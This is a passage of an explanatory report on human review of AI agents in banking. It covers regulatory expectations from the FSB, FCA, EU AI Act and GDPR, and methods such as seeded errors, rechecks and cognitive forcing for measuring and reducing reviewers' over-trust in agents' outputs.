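A bank that does find the mistake may record it in a category that doesn't show researchers an AI agent was involved. If an agent prepares a payment to the wrong account and an employee approves it, the bank could accurately record the loss as fraud, a processing error or a breach of procedure.

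Banks also have little reason to publish small losses, and US law forbids them from revealing that they have filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). Regulators mostly publish large or long-running cases, so they would rarely report a few rubber-stamped payments.

Even the large cases take years to become public. Bank of America's admitted violations go back to at least January 2018, but the OCC issued its public order in December 2024, almost seven years later. Most of the bank agents described earlier have been in use only since late 2025. If reviewers began rubber-stamping an agent's work in January 2026 and the problem took as long to emerge, the public would learn of it in December 2032.

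## What do supervisors and the law expect of human review?

Most current rules expect banks to involve people in risky AI decisions, but few require evidence that those people catch errors. If a rule only requires a person's involvement, a bank can satisfy it by having someone click "Approve", without showing that the review stops wrong results. Supervisors increasingly want effective review, but mostly say so in guidance that doesn't bind banks.

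### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators from the major economies. On October 15, 2026, it published 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI, one of them on human oversight. The practices are voluntary, and institutions can adapt them to their size and risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The law firm Skadden nevertheless expected the draft practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

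In its June 2026 draft, the FSB said that for oversight to be effective, the people responsible need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A bank reviewer lacks the ability if she has 2.8 minutes for a check that takes eight, the authority if only her manager can reject a draft, and the incentive if her target is based on how many alerts she closes.

Under the draft, banks would also assess whether overseers are effective and reward them for the quality of their decisions. They would investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, a pattern the FSB calls rubber-stamping. Investigating makes sense because a reviewer working with a very accurate agent could be right to approve nearly everything.

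One of the draft's case studies shows how a bank can measure a tool's success without measuring how well staff check its output. A medium-sized bank gave its credit approvers an AI assistant that extracts figures from small firms' documents and drafts credit proposals. Drafting time fell from more than a day to 15 minutes, and approvers rated over 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. The assistant extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. At 85% accuracy, a file with 20 figures would contain about three errors. The case study reports that the system matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in the test cases, but it does not report how many extraction errors the approvers caught.

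### When must an agent ask for approval?

In the final version, the FSB added that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The FSB also said that more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that the right amount of oversight depends on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, as well as the risk.

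A trigger is a rule about presence because it determines when a person gets involved. It can also fail because of the agent's own mistake. Suppose a bank requires a person to approve every business applicant less than a year old. The agent in the earlier example matched the four-month-old Calder Trading Ltd to a company founded in 2011. If the agent applies the trigger using its own file, it will not ask anyone for approval. The bank's software would have to apply the trigger separately, using the registration number on the application form.

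Banks also need to revisit their triggers. An agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, as the FSB notes in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A trigger set when an agent could only read accounts may be inadequate once the agent can also make payments.

The FSB's draft encouraged institutions to adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The final version drops this recommendation and instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This reason concerns how agents behave, whereas Wiles and colleagues tested how carefully managers review an "AI employee".

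Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), told Bloomberg in an interview carried by The Business Times that human oversight should happen at numerous points in a chain of AI processes as well as at the end. In the Calder case, a check straight after the register search could have stopped the error before it spread to the other five entries.

Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks could already fully automate customer checks, but should keep "some minimum level of human on the loop". In the FSB draft, a person "on the loop" intervenes periodically or only when necessary, while a person "in the loop" approves every decision. If Otaegui meant the phrase this way, a bank could meet his minimum even if nobody looked at most files. These were remarks in an interview, so they show what concerns EBA officials but do not create new duties.

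The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) AI risk guidelines also take a risk-based approach, urging institutions to apply controls in proportion to their use of AI and exposure to it. A separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, gives more detail on how a bank can authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them to a person. Wei You Pan, who works for the database company MongoDB, describes both in a Business Times letter, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. Authorisation and records can show that someone approved an action, but not whether that person would have noticed an error.

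Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint reduces. He also says banks want fewer checkpoints because of their cost. McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking AI customer-service agent, while use of the AI model made up 20% to 25%.

### Supervisors in the UK and the US

UK regulators are applying their existing rules to AI. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. According to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes having trained oversight teams and making human oversight meaningful "rather than treating it as a box-ticking exercise". The FCA also found that some firms had deployed AI tools without a clear way to escalate problems or challenge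 decisions. A reviewer at such a firm who finds an error may have no effective way to act on it.

The FCA values evidence that AI tools work. It praised a firm that tested AI-refined replies to complaints on a sample of consumers before using them, and criticised firms that accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. These examples concern the AI's output and the vendor's claims, so a bank could do both kinds of testing and still not know how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch.

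The FCA also expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance leaves the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, so individual executives remain accountable. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that the review expects people to move gradually from doing tasks to setting limits and overseeing results. An executive who sets an impossible number of reviews per day may therefore bear more responsibility than the analyst who rushes through them.

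The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety and soundness of UK banks, has no AI-specific rules either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the regulator's 2024 expectations on model risk as having "enforcement bite". These expectations apply to how banks validate and control their models, and a bank can validate a model thoroughly without testing the people who approve its output.

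In the US, federal bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. Older duties still apply to an agent's work. The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank's anti-money laundering program to include an independent audit function that tests the program, whether people or agents prepare the alerts, but it doesn't specify a test of reviewers. Testing also doesn't ensure that a bank fixes the problems it finds. In the Bank of America case, the bank kept a threshold that its own tests had shown was too high.

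### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

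Teaching Skitka's students about these errors only partly helped them, so a bank could do what Article 14 says about awareness and still have reviewers who follow wrong recommendations. The word "effectively" may require more, but the article doesn't set a detection rate or specify a test for reviewers.

A bank that uses someone else's high-risk system has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with no time to open the records arguably lacks that support.

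Banks may also struggle to get the information they need to oversee AI systems. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), researchers and staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo examined hiring systems built on another company's language model. They warn that gaps in what the supplier discloses about the model can make it harder for the organisation using the system to oversee it meaningfully.

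Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, set their credit scores or screen job applicants. It excludes fraud detection from the credit category and doesn't list anti-money laundering reviews by banks or credit assessments of companies. The garden centre's alert, the Calder application and the furniture importer's payment would all fall outside Article 14.

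The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list, including credit scoring. The new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is August 2, 2028.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can be such a decision. A lender might argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee signs every refusal.

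The EU Court of Justice considered a related argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms. It said that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation and the lender could not explain a method it did not know.

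This matters for nominal approvals because the court's test is how much the score influences the outcome. Suppose an agent scores 200 applicants as too risky, and a loan officer refuses 198 of them. Even if all 198 refusals are sound, the score has determined nearly every result. A reviewer can therefore rely on an agent appropriately, by accepting its correct outputs, while the bank still "draws strongly" on it. The court did not give a percentage at which this begins.

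SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, but a bank may run both the agent and the approval. The principle may matter less in that case, because the bank is responsible for the whole process and Article 22 can apply directly to its refusal. European data protection authorities already advised in 2018 that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A loan officer who clicks "Refuse" after considering only the agent's score would probably not meet that standard.

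Article 22 allows a bank to make automated lending decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. A bank that wrongly describes its process as human decision-making may not have set up these safeguards. It would also need a different kind of reviewer for appeals, because an employee who repeats the agent's reasons is not really reconsidering the decision.

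### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies assign to them. He also argued that requiring oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because officials can point to a person who is supposed to catch its errors.

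The experiments described earlier at least partly support his first argument, because managers missed most planted errors and testers approved most dangerous commands. But people caught some errors, and even a modest detection rate can prevent serious harm. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against assuming that review works than against having it at all.

Green's second argument, that assumptions about human review can make an unsuitable agent look acceptable, is harder to answer. Suppose a bank will let an agent assess loans only if no more than 5 wrong recommendations per 1,000 become decisions, and the agent gets 20 per 1,000 wrong. If the bank assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the errors, it expects four to get through and approves the agent. If they actually catch 40%, 12 get through, and the bank should not have approved it.

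Rules can require banks to test human oversight before they rely on it. Green proposes a similar rule for governments, under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could use it. Bank supervisors could demand the same evidence without a public vote. The table compares how close the current rules come to this.

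| Rule or guidance | Binding on banks? | What it expects of people | Does it expect evidence that review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB practices | No | Oversight that matches the risk | The June draft calls for assessing overseers |
| FCA examples | No, but the underlying rules are | Meaningful oversight | For AI tools' outcomes, but not specifically for reviewers |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | "Effectively" may imply it, but the article specifies no test of reviewers |
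| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Real influence on the decision, if the bank says it is not automated | No detection rate, but a token check isn't enough |
| Bank Secrecy Act | Yes, in the US | No AI-specific duty | Independent testing of the program as a whole |

Required tests could also become a formality. A bank could choose errors that are easy to spot to make its reviewers look good, much as Bank of America repeated a test that had given unwelcome results. So a supervisor would need to know which errors the test included and what the bank did with poor results.

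Human review can also be worth keeping for reasons other than catching errors. Pan notes that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, and a rejected loan applicant may need someone to hear their side. But a bank that keeps a reviewer for those reasons shouldn't count the review as protection against the agent's mistakes. If tests show that the reviewer misses most of them and the bank can't improve the review, it should give the agent less to decide.

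## How can a bank tell whether its reviewers are checking?

A bank can plant known errors in the review queue, have a second person recheck a sample of approved cases, track which records reviewers open, and compare reviewers' confidence with their accuracy. Its logs already show the override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, but the bank can't tell from that rate alone how many errors reviewers catch.

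### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers needlessly reject. Then

override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

In the earlier queue of 1,000 outputs, 10 are wrong. If reviewers catch 40% of these errors instead of 80%, correct overrides fall from 0.8% to 0.4% of all outputs. If reviewers also reject 2% of the correct outputs, the total override rate falls from about 2.8% to 2.4%. That is four fewer overrides a day, which is less than the typical daily variation of about five from chance alone.

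Over a month, a manager would probably notice the fall but couldn't tell what caused it. The rate would fall by the same amount if the agent improved and got only 5 outputs in 1,000 wrong, or if reviewers rejected 16 correct outputs a day instead of 20.

Deloitte's *AI Workforce Transformation* recommends tracking how often staff override the AI, how often they escalate cases, and how well they challenge the AI. It gives the hypothetical example of a credit team whose override rate falls sharply over 18 months while the model's accuracy stays the same. Improvement in the model can't explain the fall, but the team could simply have made fewer needless overrides. Even in this example, the bank learns only from a later review that analysts had stopped using their own judgement.

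A bank can compare how often a reviewer overrides the agent with the agent's known error rate, which helps in extreme cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing it. But similar rates are weak evidence that a reviewer is checking. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 1% of its drafts at random will have a matching override rate but catch only about 1% of its errors.

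Frequent agreement is also ambiguous. Spanish police followed 95% of the recommendations from a tool that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence, according to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*. The European Data Protection Supervisor said this might reflect justified trust, but questioned how much independent judgement was left. In Poland, advisers at job centres could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because overrides drew attention from their superiors. An override rate can therefore reflect what managers want as well as what reviewers think.

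Reviewers could easily game a minimum override rate by rejecting a few harmless drafts or making trivial changes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends also reading individual cases. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it.

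### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports already use seeded errors to measure how well screeners detect threats. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was planted. It also records every planted threat she misses.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added images of threats to the X-rays of 2.9% of bags. To find out whether the scores reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

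Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore helped show who was better at the job, but they overstated how many real threats screeners would find, because screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items.

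Scores also rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved or started to recognise the images. Either way, once most of them scored around 90%, the test was worse at telling them apart.

Other fields use similar tests. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that US clinical laboratories must test samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients. They propose planting flaws in AI agents' work at AI companies and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They report that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers, so banks can't yet borrow a benchmark from AI companies.

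### How many seeded errors does a bank need?

Suppose a team catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. A different 50 might have given a different result, so the bank needs a range. For *n* seeds and a measured detection rate *r*, the Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

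The resulting interval is about 67% to 89%. If ten reviewers share the 50 seeds, each gets only five. The interval for a reviewer who catches four of her five is about 38% to 96%, which is so wide that it is almost useless for judging her.

Buser and colleagues measured how many tests it takes to compare individual screeners. They judged this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average score was below 90%. They recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 214 tests on average over the four years.

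If a bank multiplies the number of tests by *k*, a reliability of *r* becomes *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Using ten seeds instead of 100 would therefore reduce a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.19, so luck would account for about four-fifths of the variation in reviewers' scores. This is only a guide, because bank reviewers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, but a bank that disciplines someone for missing four seeds out of ten may well be punishing them for bad luck.

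A reviewer who handles 100 clearances a day would meet 100 seeds in about 35 working days at the airport's rate of 2.9%, or in 200 working days at a rate of 0.5%.

### Realistic seeds

Staff can learn to recognise a fake instead of the problem it represents. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. About a third looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a bank, a planted case might stand out because the customer has no earlier alerts, or because every planted case involves split deposits.

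A bank can make convincing planted errors by changing the names and amounts in its agent's past mistakes. However, somebody eventually found those mistakes, so reviewers may catch them more often than errors nobody has noticed yet.

The AI's rationale for a planted error must also be convincing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) gave 167 security analysts queues of 25 emails. Each queue included one malicious email labelled safe and one harmless email labelled malicious, both supposedly by an AI agent. The researchers wrote a false justification for each label, avoiding details that obviously conflicted with the email.

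Banks also need to include known-correct drafts in these tests, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, reviewers of the 1,000-case queue would catch about four errors and reject 99 correct drafts.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar trade-off when AI models did the reviewing. Showing the models a detailed record of how the work was done reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. A bank that counted only missed seeded errors would see a perfect score and overlook the rise in false alarms.

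### Removing seeds and keeping staff's trust

After an airport screener reports a planted threat, the software removes it and she inspects the bag again, because it could also contain a real one. A bank needs a similar step if it tests reviewers by attaching a false rationale to a real alert. The reviewer's approval could close a genuine laundering case, so the software must hold the case and send it for a proper review. This must not delay any filing the bank owes.

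Using an invented customer avoids that risk, but a reviewer who rightly escalates the case could start an investigation that ends in a suspicious activity report about someone who does not exist. The software therefore has to intercept the case whatever the reviewer decides. Test payments should have no connection to the live payment system, and the bank should remove seeds from its official statistics and from any data it uses to improve the agent.

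Immediate feedback can also make people less careful. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted threat. A bank reviewer who learns that a suspicious case is "not a test" might likewise relax, so the bank could give her the results at the end of the week instead.

Staff may see seeds as a trap, especially if they find them by accident. The consultant Leigh Coney suggests in American Banker that companies share the results anonymously with the whole team. Airports are often stricter, and EU rules require further training for screeners who score below a set level. The more reviewers stand to lose, the more reason they have to warn one another about seeds, so the bank would have to replace them more often. People also behave differently when they suspect a test, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues think such tests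 probably overstate detection.

### How seeds change the error rate

Seeding wrong drafts makes errors more common, which can itself make reviewers catch more. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the bank adds 29 seeds, roughly the airport's rate. Reviewers then see 39 wrong drafts out of 1,029, which raises the error rate from 1% to 3.8%.

In the earlier model, a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who treats a miss as ten times worse than a needless rejection catches about 44% of errors when 1% of drafts are wrong. If she fully adjusts to the higher error rate that seeding creates, she catches about 70% and needlessly rejects about 71 correct drafts instead of 16. The bank would record a detection rate of 70%, but her detection rate would drift back towards 44% if the bank stopped seeding. With only five seeds per 1,000 drafts, she would catch about 52%.

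People may adjust less neatly than they do in the model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers by telling them how often drafts were wrong, that each lookup took 3 minutes, and that each missed error lost 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27/600 minutes). The AI reviewers nearly always checked everything or nothing, and they switched near that point. If people behaved the same way, a few more planted errors could move a team from checking nothing to checking everything.

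A bank can plant known errors in the review queue at a low, steady rate all year, so that it tests reviewers on the queue they normally see. It will then take longer to collect enough planted errors.

### Rechecking approved cases

Seeded errors cover only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends finding others by auditing a sample of the cases where people agreed with the AI. The second reviewer should work from the source records, without seeing the first decision or the agent's draft. A reviewer who started from the agent's file on Calder Trading would probably approve the wrong company too.

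If a share *q* of approvals is wrong, and the second reviewer never makes a mistake, the chance that *n* random rechecks find at least one wrong approval is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, the bank needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

In the 1,000-case queue, reviewers who catch 40% of errors miss six, so about 0.6% of approvals are wrong and the bank needs about 500 rechecks. If reviewers catch 80%, about 0.2% of approvals are wrong and the bank needs about 1,500. At eight minutes each, 500 rechecks take about 67 hours and 1,500 take about 200. If the bank rechecks 500 approvals and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

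Second reviewers also make mistakes. A second reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of correct approvals will raise about ten false objections in a sample of 500 that contains three real errors. The bank needs a third person to settle the disagreements, or it will overestimate how much its reviewers miss.

One wrong approval doesn't show whether reviewers are getting worse. The table shows roughly how many cases a bank needs in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level. It again assumes that second reviewers make no mistakes.

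| Fall in detection rate | Seeded errors per period | Rechecked approvals per period |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 40% | 23 | 3,900 |
| From 80% to 70% | 290 | 39,000 |

Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch takes a far smaller sample with planted errors than with rechecked approvals, because every planted case contains an error, while fewer than 1% of approvals do. Rechecking is therefore better for discovering new kinds of error than for tracking the detection rate.

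A bank can find errors faster by rechecking suspicious approvals first. If the quickest fifth of approvals contained half the missed errors, about 1.5% of those quick approvals would be wrong, and rechecking 200 of them would probably find at least one error. The bank should still sample the rest, because reviewers could keep their approvals out of the quickest fifth by waiting before they click.

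Managers can game this measure by selecting easy cases or a lenient second reviewer, so someone outside the team should draw the sample. Under the ICO guidance, organisations should document the sample's size and how they chose it.

### Time, records opened and confidence

A bank can use its logs to find approvals that could not have involved a proper check. If the garden centre's deposits are in a separate record and the reviewer closes the alert in 20 seconds without opening that record, she has not checked them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available. But a reviewer can have a median of four minutes even if she approves 40% of cases within seconds, so the bank should look at the full distribution of review times.

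A log of which records a reviewer opened can't show whether she understood them. She could open every link in a file and still approve the wrong company. Once reviewers know that the bank counts opened records, they can also open them all without reading them. It is more useful to log whether they opened the record most likely to settle each type of case.

The log should also distinguish reviewers' decisions from automatic defaults. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a study of court cases in which software recorded how long participants spent on each legal requirement and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. After ten minutes, the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. If a bank's software did this without labeling the result as a default, the log would show an approval that no reviewer had made.

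Coney suggests asking reviewers for confidence scores before and after they verify the AI's work. High confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent were confident even though they missed defects that caused no obvious failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal them.

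A bank should compare a reviewer's confidence in the seeded errors she approved with her confidence in correct drafts. If she gives both about 95, she can't tell which of her approvals need another look. Comparing confidence with accuracy only across the whole queue can miss this, because a reviewer's confidence scores, like an agent's, can be calibrated overall and still be no lower on the drafts that are wrong.

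Reviewers can game this measure by cautiously stating 70% confidence in every case. A scoring rule can discourage this by penalising the squared gap between stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if she was wrong. A reviewer with a 90% chance of being right has the lowest expected penalty, 0.09, if she states 90%. If she states 70%, the expected penalty rises to 0.13.

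### One detection rate, three possible causes

In a letter to The Business Times, Wei You Pan wrote that no single formula can assess whether a human checkpoint works. A bank can learn more by reading several measures together. The three invented teams below each have 4.2 minutes per clearance and catch 20 of 50 seeded errors.

| Measure | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
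| Median review time | 50 seconds | 4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Opened the deciding record | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| Average confidence in the errors they approved | 95 | 95 | 60 |
| Possible cause | Approving by habit | Not knowing what to compare | Too little time |

Team A has time to check but rarely does. Team B opens the right records and still misses the errors, so telling its members to look more often would not help much. Team C uses all its time and doubts many of its approvals.

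The causes in the last row are guesses, but the bank can test them. For example, it could give Team C eight minutes per clearance. If the team then catches 40 of the next 50 equally difficult seeds, lack of time was probably the main problem.

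## What reduces over-trust, and what does it cost?

No remedy for over-trust has had a large, consistent effect in trials, and most trials studied online volunteers, students or doctors, not bank staff. A bank may gain more by reviewing fewer cases and giving each one enough time, but only if the cases it selects contain most of the errors.

### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing holds back the agent's answer, or makes the reviewer do something before she can accept it. It suits people like Team A, who have time to check but approve by habit. Medicine has long used versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

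*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to reduce over-trust in AI advice. Online, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested both, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and gave a wrong answer.

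Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. Others worked without AI.

| Result | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
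| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct answers more than threefold, but people with no AI still did much better. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the trial gives no reason to prefer the strictest one.

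Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals, because it also made people less willing to follow correct suggestions, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, correct answers fell from about 72% to about 67%. That loss would matter more in a bank, where the agent is right more often. If both effects carried over to 1,000 drafts with 10 errors, reviewers would catch about two more errors but needlessly reject about 50 more correct drafts. Forcing would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about 26 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Missed money laundering might be that harmful, but a small reconciliation error probably would not be.

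Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the evidence that people disliked these designs is weaker than that suggests. Participants found cognitive forcing significantly more complex than immediate explanations, but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a bank that picks the design its staff prefer may pick one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

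*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Riva, who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate this kind of friction but people making routine decisions to abandon systems that demand effort. Alert review is both high-stakes and routine. Bank staff can't abandon the software, but they can enter an arbitrary first answer to get past the prompt.

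The benefit also depended on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both choices right from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to remove, with high scorers going from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. Forcing helped low scorers notice more of the AI's mistakes, but they were less likely than high scorers to go on to find the best replacement.

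### Later trials of forcing

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial that came closer to an agent's work. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompts.

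The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and its workload was no higher. But the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group without prompts. After the researchers adjusted for personal traits and differences between the tasks, the assumptions group did worse than the group without prompts, with about half the odds of giving accurate feedback. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the prompts help. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so here too the ratings didn't match the results.

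Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest, on 264 people who looked for shortest paths and 210 who corrected short texts. People relied on wrong suggestions less with partial explanations than with none, but least with full ones. The review *Who Does What* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

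In the German savings bank experiment, real bankers rated each loan before they saw the AI's rating, which is a form of forcing. Every banker did this, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate before they see a model's, but warns that a mistaken first estimate can also anchor their later judgment. It also warns that compulsory verification can become a formality.

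The time needed depends on what the first decision requires. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 clearances takes 500 of the ten reviewers' 4,200 minutes. To make a real first judgement, the reviewer has to look at the deposits herself, and if that takes three minutes each time, the total is 3,000 minutes. A bank has time to do that for some of its alerts, but hardly for all of them.

### Links to sources and warnings of uncertainty

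Explanations tend to help when they make checking easier, as a link from each claim to its source does. Splitting up the work can also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which users could verify a data analysis more easily when it was broken into editable steps and assumptions.

But the links have to lead to the right place. Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. Both search methods they tried ranked the right page first for only 13 of the figures, though always in the top three. They didn't test whether the search improved accountants' judgment. A reviewer who reaches the right page still has to find the right cell in the table, and links can't show what an agent left out.

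Uncertainty warnings are meant to focus reviewers on the drafts most likely to be wrong. In the meal experiment, one version of the immediate explanation also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. Participants did not do significantly better with this version than with the explanation alone.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that current language models can't reliably express uncertainty and tend to sound fluent and confident by default. A warning on 50 drafts may also reassure the reviewer about the other 950, much as Skitka's students were reassured when their aid gave no alert. Displaying a warning takes almost no effort, but testing whether it appears on the right drafts requires a large sample of fully rechecked cases.

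### Practice on real failures

Training seems to help more when it covers specific mistakes than when it tells people to be careful. Even then, the benefit can be narrow. In Skitka's flight experiment, lessons about errors of commission and omission reduced only errors of commission.

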